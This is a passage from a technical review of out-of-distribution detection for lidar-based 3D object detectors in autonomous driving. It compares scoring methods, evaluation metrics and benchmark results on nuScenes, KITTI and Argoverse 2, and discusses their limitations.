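CODA has 1,500 scenes, including 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes, with 5,937 corner cases in 34 classes. It is of limited use for testing lidar detectors because its labels are boxes in the camera images, which do not give an object's distance or 3D size. Li and colleagues tested camera detectors on it, and the best reached 12.8% recall, averaged over several thresholds for the overlap between predicted and labeled boxes. They avoided AP because CODA labels only objects that could obstruct the vehicle, so correct detections of other objects would count as false positives.

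Here too, whether an object counts as novel depends on the list of known classes. Traffic cones, barriers and similar street furniture make up most of the corner cases, but nuScenes treats both cones and barriers as known classes. The 0.1% figure is also uncertain because nobody checked the 90% of scenes that the program had set aside, and the program ignored very small or distant clusters, which are the hazards a lidar detector is most likely to miss.

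### Matching detections to objects

Pasting with a 0.3 rule ensures that each unknown object has a detection. An object from a held-out class may have none, so evaluators must first match detections to objects.

For each scan, Soum-Fontez and colleagues keep the detections above a confidence cut-off. Starting with the most confident, they match each detection to the nearest unmatched labelled object, provided that the two centres lie within a set distance of each other. They discard any detections and labelled objects left unmatched. In the remaining pairs, known objects are the positive class.

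Most unknown objects don't get that far. Their match rates of 12.9% in nuScenes and 24.1% in Argoverse 2 compare with 45.0% and 50.2% for known objects. (Another table in the same paper gives 26.2% for unknown objects in Argoverse 2 at what should be the same settings.)

Soum-Fontez and colleagues then varied the cut-offs but kept the same classifier, which they had trained with labels for the unknown classes. The last column of this table is not in their paper. It is the match rate multiplied by the share of matched unknown objects that the classifier flags (100% minus FPR-95).

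| Confidence cut-off | Distance limit | Match rate, unknown | Match rate, known | AUROC | FPR-95 | Flagged, of all unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 2.0 m | 38.9% | 55.4% | 84.9% | 62.8% | 14.5% |
| below 0.1 | 0.5 m | 22.8% | 49.3% | 91.0% | 43.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 m | 26.2% | 50.6% | 88.6% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 11.7% | 42.4% | 91.4% | 38.7% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 39.0% | 93.6% | 32.6% | 5.1% |

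Both metrics improve from the top row to the bottom row: AUROC rises from 84.9% to 93.6% and FPR-95 nearly halves. But the share of unknown objects that the system flags falls from 14.5% to 5.1%, because the match rate drops from 38.9% to 7.6%. Choosing settings by AUROC alone would therefore select the ones that catch the fewest unknown objects.

Part of the rise probably comes from dropping hard cases. A higher confidence cut-off removes faint and half-hidden objects, both known and unknown, which a classifier is most likely to confuse. With the distance limit fixed at 2 metres, raising the cut-off to 0.5 increased AUROC from 84.9% to 91.4%.

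A distance limit of two metres, which is more than the length of a stroller, can match a box to the wrong object. Suppose a detector outputs two boxes for a man pushing a stroller. The more confident box is matched to the man. If the stroller is within the limit and has no box of its own, the second box is matched to it, and the method is then expected to flag an ordinary pedestrian as unknown. A limit of half a metre prevents most such errors but can reject correct detections of long objects. If the lidar captures only the rear of an articulated bus, the detector can easily misjudge the centre by more than half a metre.

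Soum-Fontez and colleagues chose cut-offs of 0.3 and 2 metres as a compromise, and they ask other researchers to report their own cut-offs and the detector's recall. They also criticise the nuScenes benchmark for not reporting how many unknown objects its results cover. Processing detections in order of the detector's confidence instead of the OOD score raised AUROC by 2.0 points.

One way to avoid matching is to compute the scores for the labelled boxes themselves, as in a nuScenes study described in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*. The test then includes every object, but it no longer accounts for a detector's missed objects or misplaced boxes.

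Research on camera images uses measures that count misses. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) borrows these measures from open-set detection. A detection counts as a success only if its box overlaps an unknown object by more than half and is labeled "unknown". The measures distinguish misses where the box is in the right place but has a known label from misses where the object has no box.

The older open-set measures don't solve the problem either. One of them, absolute open-set error, counts the boxes in which the detector gives an unknown object a known label. A detector that ignored every unknown object would therefore get a perfect score of zero. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) concludes that researchers also need to report AP for unknown objects, and finds that few do. It suggests that this may be because it is hard to specify which unknown objects a detector should find. Calculating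 AP requires deciding, for example, whether a box around an unlabelled dustbin is a correct detection or a false positive.

### How many flags would be correct

When unknown objects are rare, a larger share of the objects flagged as unknown are false alarms, but AUROC and FPR-95 don't reflect this. On a road, nearly every object the detector boxes is a known one. Huang and colleagues resampled their data so that known and unknown objects were equally common, so their test doesn't measure how useful a flag would be on a road.

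Kösel and colleagues report that their classifier flags 63% of unknown objects when it accepts 95% of known ones. If every labelled object in the nuScenes benchmark had a matching detection, the classifier would wrongly flag 5% of the 204,528 known objects, or 10,226, and correctly flag 63% of the 4,513 unknown ones, or 2,843. About 22% of the flags would be correct. False flags would average 68 per twenty-second drive, counting only the annotated frames.

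The calculation has a general form. If there are r known objects for every unknown one, and the method flags a share t of unknown objects and a share f of known objects, then

share of correct flags = t / (t + f · r)

In nuScenes, r, the ratio of known to unknown objects, is about 45. If a method wrongly flags 5% of known objects (f = 5%), only 31% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every unknown object. If it catches 63% of unknown objects (t = 63%), f would have to fall to about 1.4% for half of its flags to be correct, which means accepting 98.6% of known objects. Raising the threshold that far would normally reduce t as well, so f would have to be even lower.

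The problem gets worse because some objects are not matched to any detection. At the nuScenes match rates from Soum-Fontez and colleagues, the same counts would leave 582 unknown and 92,038 known objects with a detection.

| | Every object has a detection | Match rates of 12.9% and 45.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects flagged | 2,843 | 367 |
| Known objects flagged | 10,226 | 4,602 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 22% | 7% |
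| Share of all unknown objects flagged | 63% | 8% |

This comparison is only illustrative, because it combines figures from two papers. Kösel and colleagues matched detections to objects within 0.5 metres, while Soum-Fontez and colleagues used their own trained detector, a limit of 2 metres and a confidence cut-off of 0.3. The detector may also have found an unmatched object but placed its box slightly too far from the labelled centre. Both columns leave out flags on detections that match no labelled object, some of which would be false alarms and others useful, like the signboard. Still, if match rates are close to these, the figure in "63% of unknown objects flagged" applies only to the minority of unknown objects that the detector had already found.

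AUPR-E falls when unknown objects are rare, which is why it is so much lower than AUROC in these benchmarks. The classifier in this example has an AUROC of 89.0% and an AUPR-E of 24.7%. AUPR-S, by contrast, is high even for random scores, which would give about 97.8% with the full nuScenes counts. This makes the difference between methods at 99.7% and 99.8% hard to interpret.

AUPR-E can still be too optimistic if researchers leave out scans without unknown objects. Soum-Fontez and colleagues did this, and their AUPR-E rose from 12.6% to 20.0%, because such scans can only add false alarms. A vehicle spends most of its time in scenes with no unknown objects. If unknown objects were ten times rarer than in nuScenes, about 3% of the flags would be correct, even if every object were detected.

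## Scores computed from a frozen detector

Flagging a box takes the least computation when the OOD score comes from numbers the detector has already produced. This approach needs no examples of unknown objects and does not change the boxes. Most of these scores were first developed for image classifiers. Some use only the logits, and others use the features from which the detector computes them. *FindMeIfYouCan* adapts such methods to camera detectors by computing one score for each detected object.

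### Scores from the logits

Take one detection with K logits l₁ to l_K, the largest being l_max. The oldest baseline is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

MSP = exp(l_max) / Σ exp(l_k)

Networks tend to be more confident on familiar inputs, so a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests an unknown object. A simpler score, MaxLogit, is the largest class logit, l_max. The sigmoid function increases with the logit, so MaxLogit ranks detections in the same order as their highest sigmoid confidence.

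ODIN adds two things to the softmax. It divides the logits by a temperature T, and it shifts the input x by a small step ε in the direction that raises the result:

S = exp(l_max/T) / Σ exp(l_k/T)

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ ln S)

The step is supposed to raise S more for known inputs than for unknown ones. Kösel and colleagues left it out for lidar and set T to 1,000. At that temperature exp(l/T) is almost 1 + l/T, which gives

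S ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (l_max − m)/T)

where m is the mean logit. ODIN then ranks detections by how far the largest logit stands above the average one.

The energy score is

E = −T ln Σ exp(l_k/T)

usually with T = 1. One high logit is enough to make the energy low, and a high energy suggests an unknown object.

The scores can disagree badly about the same boxes. Here are three invented detections from a detector with the classes car, bicycle and pedestrian:

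| | Nearby car (4.0, 0.5, −1.0) | Distant car (0.5, −3.0, −4.0) | Stroller (−2.0, 0.8, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MaxLogit | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Highest sigmoid confidence | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Largest logit minus mean (ODIN) | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.07 |
| Energy | −4.04 | −0.54 | −1.63 |

MSP gives the two car detections nearly the same score, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Their energy scores differ by 3.5. Whether this difference helps depends on why the second detection has low logits. If it were an unknown object that faintly resembled a car, energy would catch it and MSP would miss it. If it is a car that returned seven points, energy raises a false alarm.

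The stroller shows a second weakness. Energy ranks it as more familiar than the distant car, although the detector can't decide between bicycle and pedestrian. The formulas for MSP and energy (with T = 1) combine into

E = ln(MSP) − l_max

so indecision between classes, which lowers MSP, also lowers the energy. If indecision is a sign of an unknown object, energy uses it with the wrong sign.

### Entropy and disagreement

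Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

The entropy is 0.17 for the nearby car, 0.19 for the distant one and 0.79 for the stroller. The maximum for three classes is ln 3, or 1.10.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Feng and colleagues used for KITTI vehicles, runs the detector repeatedly and gives three scores. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction, aleatoric entropy is the average of the runs' entropies, and mutual information is the first minus the second.

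These scores come from a "frozen" detector only in a loose sense, because a finished detector would have to be modified and retrained before they could be computed. For PointPillars, Huang and colleagues added dropout layers that switch off half of the units and changed the output from sigmoid to softmax. The modified detector performed about as well as the original.

### One feature vector per detection

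An image classifier produces one set of features per image, but a lidar detector produces a bird's-eye-view feature map that may contain forty objects or none, so the features for each box have to come from that box's part of the map.

Huang and colleagues take a single vector from the feature map, where each PointPillars anchor has one location. To collect training vectors, they copy the features at the location of each positive anchor. One car may match several anchors, and they treat the resulting vectors as separate examples. At test time, they copy the vector at the location of the anchor that produced the final box. They also tried three earlier layers, after enlarging the smaller maps to the same size.

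CenterPoint has no anchors, so Kösel and colleagues read the map at the centre of the box. The centre rarely coincides with a grid point, so they interpolate between the four nearest vectors. If it lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way up, then

f = (1 − a)(1 − b)F₀₀ + a(1 − b)F₁₀ + (1 − a)bF₀₁ + abF₁₁

For a = 0.25 and b = 0.5 the four weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. The result has 512 numbers.

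Newer transformer-based detectors don't need the lookup. They keep a list of candidate objects, called queries, and refine each one against the scan. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) uses the final query itself, a vector of 256 numbers.

### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis distance treats each known class as a bell-shaped cloud of training vectors, with mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. The score is the distance to the nearest cloud:

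d² = min over k of (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (f − μ_k)

The covariance determines how much a deviation in each feature adds to the distance. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A vector that is off by 1 only in the first feature has a distance of 1, while one that is off by 1 only in the second has a distance of 10.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training vectors without assuming a shape. It works with a similarity between vectors, typically exp(−γ‖f − f′‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. This similarity corresponds to a mapping φ into a space where a vector unlike all the training data lies at a right angle to them. The machine finds a plane that separates most of the training data from the origin by the widest possible margin, and the score is the signed distance from it, up to scale:

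g(f) = w · φ(f) − ρ

A negative value means an outlier. Huang and colleagues trained one machine per class, allowed about 1% of the training vectors to fall outside, and used the highest of the three scores.

A normalising flow estimates the probability density of the features. It learns a reversible function z = h(f) that stretches and bends the cloud of training vectors until it resembles a standard Gaussian, whose density is easy to calculate. The density of the original vector is then

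ln p(f) = ln N(z; 0, I) + ln |det(∂z/∂f)|

The last term corrects for the stretching. RealNVP, the flow used in all the lidar work here, keeps this term cheap. Each layer splits the vector into halves f₁ and f₂, passes f₁ through unchanged, and computes

z₂ = f₂ · exp(s(f₁)) + t(f₁)

where small networks supply s and t. The function is easy to reverse, and the logarithm of the determinant is just the sum of the values in s. The next layer swaps the halves.

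*Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes a mixture of Gaussians with one Gaussian per class, in which a low total density means high uncertainty.

### The KITTI comparison of 2022

Huang and colleagues compared seven scores on pasted objects from four sources and repeated the experiment three times. The columns for each source give AUROC in per cent.

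| Score | CARLA | KITTI, ignored | KITTI, mistaken for pedestrians | Waymo | All: AUROC | All: FPR-95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising flow | 93.6 | 85.8 | 91.7 | 85.4 | 90.3 | 26.7 |
| Maximum softmax | 96.0 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 33.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.3 | 86.3 | 72.5 | 88.3 | 83.8 | 51.0 |
| Predictive entropy | 85.3 | 78.7 | 86.9 | 80.6 | 83.5 | 39.6 |
| Aleatoric entropy | 85.3 | 78.2 | 86.8 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 41.8 |
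| One-class SVM | 66.5 | 67.0 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Mutual information | 45.0 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 97.1 |

The flow's lead over softmax in AUROC is smaller than its own variation between repeats. The comparison also favors the flow, because Huang and colleagues report whichever layer did best on the test for the three feature scores, while softmax involves no choice of layer. The flow's lead in FPR-95 is more convincing.

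The score with the highest AUROC depends on the source of the out-of-distribution objects. Softmax is best for simulated objects and for objects that the KITTI benchmark ignores, the flow is best for the signs and bike racks that PointPillars mistook for pedestrians, and the Mahalanobis distance is best for excavators and motorcycles from Waymo. Huang and colleagues suggest combining scores but leave this for later work.

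Mutual information did worse than chance on the simulated objects. Predictions varied less across dropout runs for pasted CARLA objects than for real cars and pedestrians. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known objects, mutual information detected only about 3% of the unknown ones.

### Later comparisons with held-out classes

The later tests use CenterPoint and real objects from classes left out of its list. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR-95, in per cent.

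| Score | nuScenes, voxels | nuScenes, pillars | Argoverse 2, voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.9 / 44.6 | 90.4 / 46.0 | – |
| ODIN | 87.8 / 48.6 | 88.8 / 56.5 | 85.9 / 61.6 |
| MaxLogit | 85.9 / 55.9 | 85.6 / 66.9 | 76.6 / 86.5 |
| Detector's own confidence | 85.1 / 63.0 | 85.2 / 70.5 | 76.6 / 86.5 |
| Energy | 82.2 / 73.8 | 78.8 / 89.2 | 65.8 / 94.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | – | 75.4 / 69.7 |
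| Normalising flow | 67.0 / 85.9 | – | – |

The first column comes from the 2024 benchmark by Kösel and colleagues, and the pillar column comes from their 2026 comparison. The 2026 comparison also reports voxel figures, but they are identical to the 2024 figures and so don't independently confirm them. It does not include the flow. The Argoverse 2 figures are from Soum-Fontez and colleagues.

The flow did worse on nuScenes than on KITTI, while softmax hardly changed, from 90.0% to 88.9%. The reversal is therefore due to the flow alone. The KITTI comparison didn't include energy, so energy's poor result on nuScenes contradicts only the expectation from image classification, where researchers introduced it as an improvement on softmax.

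The scores computed from logits rank in the same order in both nuScenes columns, and the Argoverse 2 results are consistent with that order. The order also follows from the formulas if indecision between classes is a better sign of an unknown object than low logits are. MSP and high-temperature ODIN depend only on the gaps between logits, while MaxLogit ignores them. For a given maximum logit, smaller gaps make an object look more familiar under Energy, which is the wrong direction if indecision signals an unknown object. Energy ranks below MaxLogit in all three columns.

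MaxLogit and the detector's own confidence should rank boxes identically, as they do on Argoverse 2. Their results differ on nuScenes, probably because CenterPoint has a separate set of heatmaps for each group of similar classes. The confidence comes from the class that produced the box, whereas Kösel and colleagues took MaxLogit as the largest logit across all the heatmaps. The two scores can therefore differ when CenterPoint puts both a bicycle box and a pedestrian box on a stroller.

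Even with the best of these scores, most flags are wrong. With about 45 known objects for every unknown one, and assuming every object was detected, 20% of the flags from softmax and 10% of those from energy would be correct at the usual threshold.

### What researchers have tested about the rankings

The choice of unknown objects can by itself change how the scores rank. Huang and colleagues compared the same scores on the same detector and changed only the source of the objects. Three different scores ranked first, depending on the source. This is the strongest evidence on the question, but it covers only pasted objects.

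Replacing voxels with pillars barely changed the ranking of the scores on nuScenes, but it widened the gaps between them, and the energy score's FPR-95 rose from 73.8% to 89.2%. Both versions are CenterPoint with sigmoid outputs, so the comparison can't show how the scores would perform on an anchor-based detector or one trained with a softmax.

The source of the logits affects the results too. Kösel and colleagues (2026) also tested several scores on logits from a small added network that compares each object's features with text descriptions. On those logits, MaxLogit separated known from unknown objects better than softmax did, with the same frozen detector and scenes.

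How well a feature-based score works depends on which layer the features come from. Huang and colleagues got their best results for the normalizing flow and the Mahalanobis distance with features from the last layer before the output, and for the one-class SVM with features from an earlier layer. The Mahalanobis distance did much worse on logits than on features, contrary to earlier advice from image classification.

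Evaluation settings can matter as much as the choice of score. When Soum-Fontez and colleagues varied the cut-offs, the AUROC of their trained classifier changed by more than the gap between softmax and energy on nuScenes with voxels. The scores above may respond differently to the cut-offs.

### Explanations that remain inference

Sigmoid training probably explains much of the energy score's failure. An image classifier trained with softmax learns only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. A detector trained with sigmoids is instead trained to lower every logit wherever there is no labelled object. The overall level of its logits therefore reflects how confident it is that an object is present, and energy and MaxLogit mostly measure that level.

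Sparse known objects would make scores based on raw logits less reliable, because they get low logits, as unknown objects do. FPR-95 is especially sensitive to this because its threshold must accept 95% of known objects. If a tenth of the known objects are sparse, the threshold has to fall among their scores, and every unknown object that scores higher is accepted as known. Softmax scores avoid some of this problem, because a sparse car can still look far more like a car than like a pedestrian.

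The explanation fits the formulas and the evidence that uncertainty rises with distance, but none of the three comparisons separates objects by the number of lidar points they returned. A simple test would be to compare the scores only on objects with similar point counts, say 50 to 100. If sparse cars are the problem, energy should do about as well as softmax on those objects.

The softmax figures for KITTI and nuScenes may describe different scores. A softmax over three classes always gives one of them at least 0.33, so every anchor on KITTI would have passed the 0.3 cut-off. Huang and colleagues' detector therefore presumably has a fourth output for background. In that case, its softmax score also falls when the detector assigns more probability to background, and the closest counterpart on nuScenes is the detector's own confidence, at 85.1%.

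The flow's collapse has at least two possible explanations. The first is the switch from pasted to real objects. A feature vector covers some of an object's surroundings, so the flow may have responded partly to the pasted objects' missing shadows. This can't explain why the flow's results differed so much across the four KITTI sources, which all lacked shadows.

The other possible explanation is training, since a spread of 13 points between runs suggests that the flow on nuScenes had not settled on a good estimate of the density. Kösel and colleagues used 32 layers with networks 1,024 units wide, on vectors of 512 numbers from ten classes, compared with three classes in KITTI. Beemelmanns and colleagues also fitted flows to a lidar detector on nuScenes, but they used one flow per class, networks 32 units wide and vectors half as long. Their densities helped correct confidence on corrupted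 data, so flows can work on nuScenes features, although correcting confidence is easier than finding strollers.

### Ensembles and other uncertainty methods

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured calibration. In a well-calibrated detector, for example, 70% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Their main measure, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes, was 15.5% for the lidar detector without correction.

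Two methods that combine repeated predictions did not reduce the gap, which was 16.0% for an ensemble of six separately trained networks and 16.5% for six dropout runs. Both also lowered mAP from 54.5%, to 50.8% for the ensemble and 51.8% for dropout. The weak point was the step that matches boxes for the same object across the six sets of predictions, because it often merged boxes from neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones in a row. Other merging rules and larger ensembles did not help.

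Ordinary calibration did far better. Platt scaling, which multiplies each logit by one constant and adds another, reduced the gap to 2.3% when fitted separately for each class. On artificially corrupted data, Platt scaling reduced the gap from 22.5% to 7.0%, and adjusting the scaling by the flow's density reduced it only slightly further, to 6.8%. A mixture of Gaussians worked nearly as well as the flow for this adjustment and took 0.6 milliseconds instead of 9.

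Good calibration alone doesn't help find unknown objects. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier doesn't change how boxes within a class rank by score, so if a stroller misclassified as a pedestrian scored higher than a real pedestrian before scaling, it still does afterwards.

Earlier methods that merge repeated predictions had better results on KITTI. *LiDAR-MIMO* (Pitropov, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaces an ensemble with a single network that takes several inputs at once and has a separate output head for each. Its uncertainty estimates were comparable to those of dropout and ensembles, and it could run twice as fast. *Laplace Approximation Based Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in 3D Object Detection* (2023) replaces the trained weights with a Gaussian distribution around them, and reports better uncertainty estimates on KITTI than either dropout or ensembles. Beemelmanns and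 colleagues point out that KITTI has only three classes, while nuScenes has ten and many small objects close together, which makes repeated predictions harder to merge.

Ensembles can also flag the wrong points. In a comparison of methods that label every lidar point, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) found that an ensemble flagged the boundary between a bicycle and the street, or between grass and road, instead of the unknown objects. The paper's own Gaussian-mixture method matched the unknown objects more closely but sometimes flagged fences, poles and cyclists that the network had misclassified. On the STU road hazards, however, an ensemble performed best of the methods tested, though its performance was still very low.

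Evidential learning tries to get the same information from a single run. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class, and then

S = Σ (e_k + 1), p_k = (e_k + 1)/S, u = K/S

where u is the uncertainty. With three classes and evidence (9, 9, 0), u is 0.14 and the two leading classes have a probability of 0.48 each. With no evidence at all, u is 1 and every class has 0.33. The method can thus distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, which a softmax can't do.

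*Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning* (Durasov, 2024) applied this method to 3D detectors and used the uncertainty to check automatically generated labels. A second detector trained on the checked labels gained about 1% in mAP. *Uncertainty Guided Data Curation* (Durasov, 2026) fine-tuned only a small part of each detector, which is close to keeping it frozen, and accuracy was virtually unchanged. For cameras, *Ev-YOLO* (2026) uses evidence for both the class and the box. Its position uncertainty separated correct from incorrect detections, and more clearly when the test data differed from the training data.

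For unknown objects in lidar, the results for energy are a warning. If the network computes its evidence as e_k = exp(l_k), the uncertainty becomes

u = K / (K + exp(−E))

and ranks detections exactly as energy does. Evidential training may produce logits better suited to this than CenterPoint's. But a distant car offers little evidence for any class, and u would be high for it as well.

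## Training an added classifier on artificial unknown objects

Softmax and energy scoring apply a fixed formula to a detector's outputs. A developer who has examples of unknown objects could instead train a small network to distinguish them from known objects. Real examples are scarce, so researchers make artificial ones, mostly by distorting known objects or their features. This method helps only if a classifier trained on the artificial objects also flags real unknown objects.

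### Rescaling known objects

Kösel and colleagues start from a CenterPoint detector trained on nuScenes and leave its weights unchanged. In each training scan, they randomly pick half of the known objects that have at least five points and rescale them, drawing separate factors for width, length and height. Each factor has an 80% chance of being between 0.1 and 0.5 and a 20% chance of being between 1.5 and 3. They apply the factors to the object's labelled box and the points inside it, then label the object unknown.

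No factor is close to 1, because an object rescaled only slightly would still look like an ordinary member of its class. About 51% (0.8³) of the artificial objects shrink along all three axes, and fewer than 1% grow along all three. The rest shrink along some axes and grow along others. A car the size of the PointPillars anchor might become 0.5 metres wide, 7.8 metres long and 0.6 metres high.

No lidar would record such objects. Kösel and colleagues acknowledge this but say it affects only the training scans, since they test on real objects. However, it could also affect what the classifier learns. Rescaling keeps the number of points the same, so a car shrunk to 0.3 of its size along every axis has about eleven times as many points as a real object of that size at the same distance. The gap in the points behind it also keeps the outline of the original car. A classifier could learn to rely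 on these signs, which would not help it recognise a real stroller. Because the test objects are real, this would lower the classifier's test results rather than inflate them.

The classifier receives three inputs for each object:

- 512 features, interpolated at the centre of the box from the last feature map before the detector's outputs
- the seven numbers that describe the box, which a linear layer expands to 64
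- the ten logits and the predicted class, which another linear layer expands to 64

Kösel and colleagues included the box and the logits so that the classifier could pick up contradictions, such as a pedestrian of unusual size. Three layers reduce the 640 numbers to 320, then 160, then one, and a sigmoid turns the result into an OOD score g between 0 and 1. The loss for one object is

L = −y ln g − (1 − y) ln(1 − g)

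where y is 1 for an artificial unknown object and 0 for a known one. With these dimensions, the added network has about 260,000 weights. It takes about 2 milliseconds per scan.

During training, the classifier takes its inputs from the labelled boxes, because the detector misses most of the artificial objects. In use, it takes them from predicted boxes, which are a less reliable clue to whether an object is unknown. Every artificial object in training came with a box as distorted as the object itself, but if CenterPoint mistakes a stroller for a pedestrian, it will probably predict a box of ordinary pedestrian size.

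To avoid fitting the artificial objects too closely, Kösel and colleagues trained for only five passes through the data and cut the learning rate to about an eighth of its initial value by the halfway point. They also turned off a common augmentation that pastes extra known objects into the scans, because it made the results worse.

### Results on nuScenes

The classifier reached an FPR-95 of 36.96% and an AUPR-E of 24.68%, averaged over five runs with nearly identical results. Softmax, the best of the scores computed from logits, reached 44.60% and 13.74%. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 88.96% and 88.87%.

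These results are compatible because AUPR-E depends mostly on the highest OOD scores, while AUROC gives every pair of objects the same weight. The boxes with the classifier's highest OOD scores contain more real unknown objects than those with softmax's highest scores. Since the AUROC is the same, the classifier must do worse elsewhere in the ranking, giving some unknown objects lower scores than many known ones. These plausibly include police vehicles and ambulances, which have the size and shape of ordinary vehicles and don't look much like any rescaled car.

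Some training labels also contradict each other. A truck 7 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high has roughly the dimensions of a small car when scaled to half size along every axis, but it is labelled "unknown". Kösel and colleagues suggest that such cases teach the classifier to flag some ordinary vehicles as unknown, and that this is why its AUPR-S is slightly lower than that of softmax (99.73% against 99.79%).

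They also varied the design. All figures are in per cent.

| Version | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 37.0 | 24.7 |
| Features from the 3D encoder | 56.4 | 9.7 |
| Features from the 2D layer after the encoder | 46.4 | 12.3 |
| Features from the 2D backbone | 39.1 | 19.7 |
| Features only, without box or logits | 39.5 | 20.8 |
| Features and box | 39.0 | 20.5 |
| Features, logits and predicted class | 38.0 | 23.9 |
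| Same factor for all three axes | 39.0 | 20.7 |

The results depend most on which layer supplies the features. Earlier work on camera images found that layers combining batch normalisation with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, are the most sensitive to unknown objects. In CenterPoint only the 3D encoder has both, and its features gave the worst results. Kösel and colleagues attribute this to the later layers containing more information about what an object is.

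Adding the box to the features made almost no difference, which is consistent with the mismatch between labelled and predicted boxes. Adding the logits and predicted class helped more. But the features alone gave an AUPR-E well above softmax's, so most of the gain over softmax comes from the feature map.

However, the gain depends on the detector. Kösel and colleagues reported in 2026 that, with the pillar version of CenterPoint, the rescaling method had an FPR-95 of 66.7%, far worse than softmax.

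### Outliers made from feature vectors

In *LS-VOS*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023) distorted the detector's feature vectors rather than the point cloud. They wanted to identify false detections, such as roadside vegetation boxed as a pedestrian. They count a box as an outlier if its overlap with the labelled objects is below 0.7 for vehicles or 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Outliers therefore include both a stroller boxed as a pedestrian and a slightly misplaced box around a real car. Their results measure how well a score identifies wrong boxes of any kind, so they are not directly comparable with results for unknown objects on nuScenes.

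LS-VOS builds on VOS, a method for camera images that fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples improbable vectors from it. Piroli and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with an auto-encoder, a pair of networks trained to compress a vector and then restore it. The encoder e compresses a known object's feature vector u, together with its predicted class, to 128 numbers. The program adds noise to these numbers before the decoder d restores the vector:

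v = d(e(u) + β(α + o))

Each element of o is a random number between 0 and 1, while α sets the minimum noise and β sets its scale. With the standard settings of α = 0.25 and β = 1, each of the 128 numbers rises by between 0.25 and 1.25. Because the noise is never negative, all the outliers shift in roughly the same direction within the compressed space, so the classifier may get little training on deviations in other directions.

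An added network f learns to give outliers high scores and known objects low ones, with the loss

L = −mean of σ(f) over outliers − mean of (1 − σ(f)) over known objects

where σ is the sigmoid. The outliers include real false detections from the training scans as well as the synthetic vectors. The detector keeps training along with the added network, so LS-VOS is not a post-hoc method.

Piroli and colleagues used PV-RCNN++, a detector that combines voxels with individual points. On KITTI, their method had an FPR-95 of 26.5%, compared with 32.3% for the unmodified detector's confidence. On Waymo, the figures were 32.8% and 40.1%. Detection accuracy hardly changed overall. On KITTI, AP rose by 4 points for pedestrians and fell by a little over 1 point each for cars and cyclists.

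Most of the simpler outliers did nearly as well. On KITTI, vectors of random noise reduced FPR-95 to 29.0%, more than half of the improvement. VOS reached 28.4%, and blending known features with those of false detections reached 27.9%. Adding noise to known features gave 33.2%, slightly worse than the unmodified detector. Piroli and colleagues did not report results for a version trained on real false detections without synthetic vectors, so it is unclear how much the auto-encoder contributes.

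The training also raised calibration error, from 0.28 to 0.35. When Piroli and colleagues gave the outlier loss five times its standard weight, FPR-95 reached its lowest value (20.6%), but calibration error rose to 0.41. The detectors trained with synthetic outliers tended to predict more boxes per scan, which complicates the comparison with the unmodified detector. If many of the additional boxes are obviously wrong, FPR-95 improves even if the difficult cases are as hard as before. Studies with a frozen detector avoid this problem because they compare all scores on the same boxes.

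The normalising flow's AUROC had collapsed to 67.0% on nuScenes. Piroli and colleagues also fitted a flow with the same number and width of layers, using the features of PV-RCNN++, and its AUROC for false detections was 92.2% on KITTI and 92.3% on Waymo. The flow's size therefore can't fully explain the collapse, although their feature vectors were only half as long and their flow had a different target.

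### HD-OOD3D and a doubtful figure

Soum-Fontez and colleagues returned to detecting unknown objects with a frozen CenterPoint. Their method, HD-OOD3D, last revised in September 2025, keeps the three-layer classifier but changes how it takes features from the feature map and how it is trained. They describe the 512-channel feature map and the interpolation as new, though in their ablation they credit both to Kösel and colleagues.

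Pooling over three-by-three blocks of cells keeps the largest value of each feature. If the detector misplaces the centre of a box by one cell, the block still covers the right location.

Focal loss reduces the weight of objects that the classifier already handles well. If q is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct answer, the basic form is

L = −(1 − q)^γ ln q

With γ = 2, a common choice, an object with q = 0.95 keeps 0.25% of its usual weight and one with q = 0.5 keeps 25%. This is meant to keep the many easy known objects from outweighing the few unknown ones.

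Soum-Fontez and colleagues compared designs by training each version with the true labels of the unknown classes in Argoverse 2. The basic version copies 192 features from the nearest grid cell and uses the same loss as Kösel and colleagues. Results are in per cent.

| Version | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E | AUPR-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.2 | 52.6 | 17.6 | 70.4 |
| Basic with focal loss | 86.8 | 50.6 | 15.7 | 99.7 |
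| Basic with pooling | 88.7 | 44.5 | 26.5 | 71.8 |
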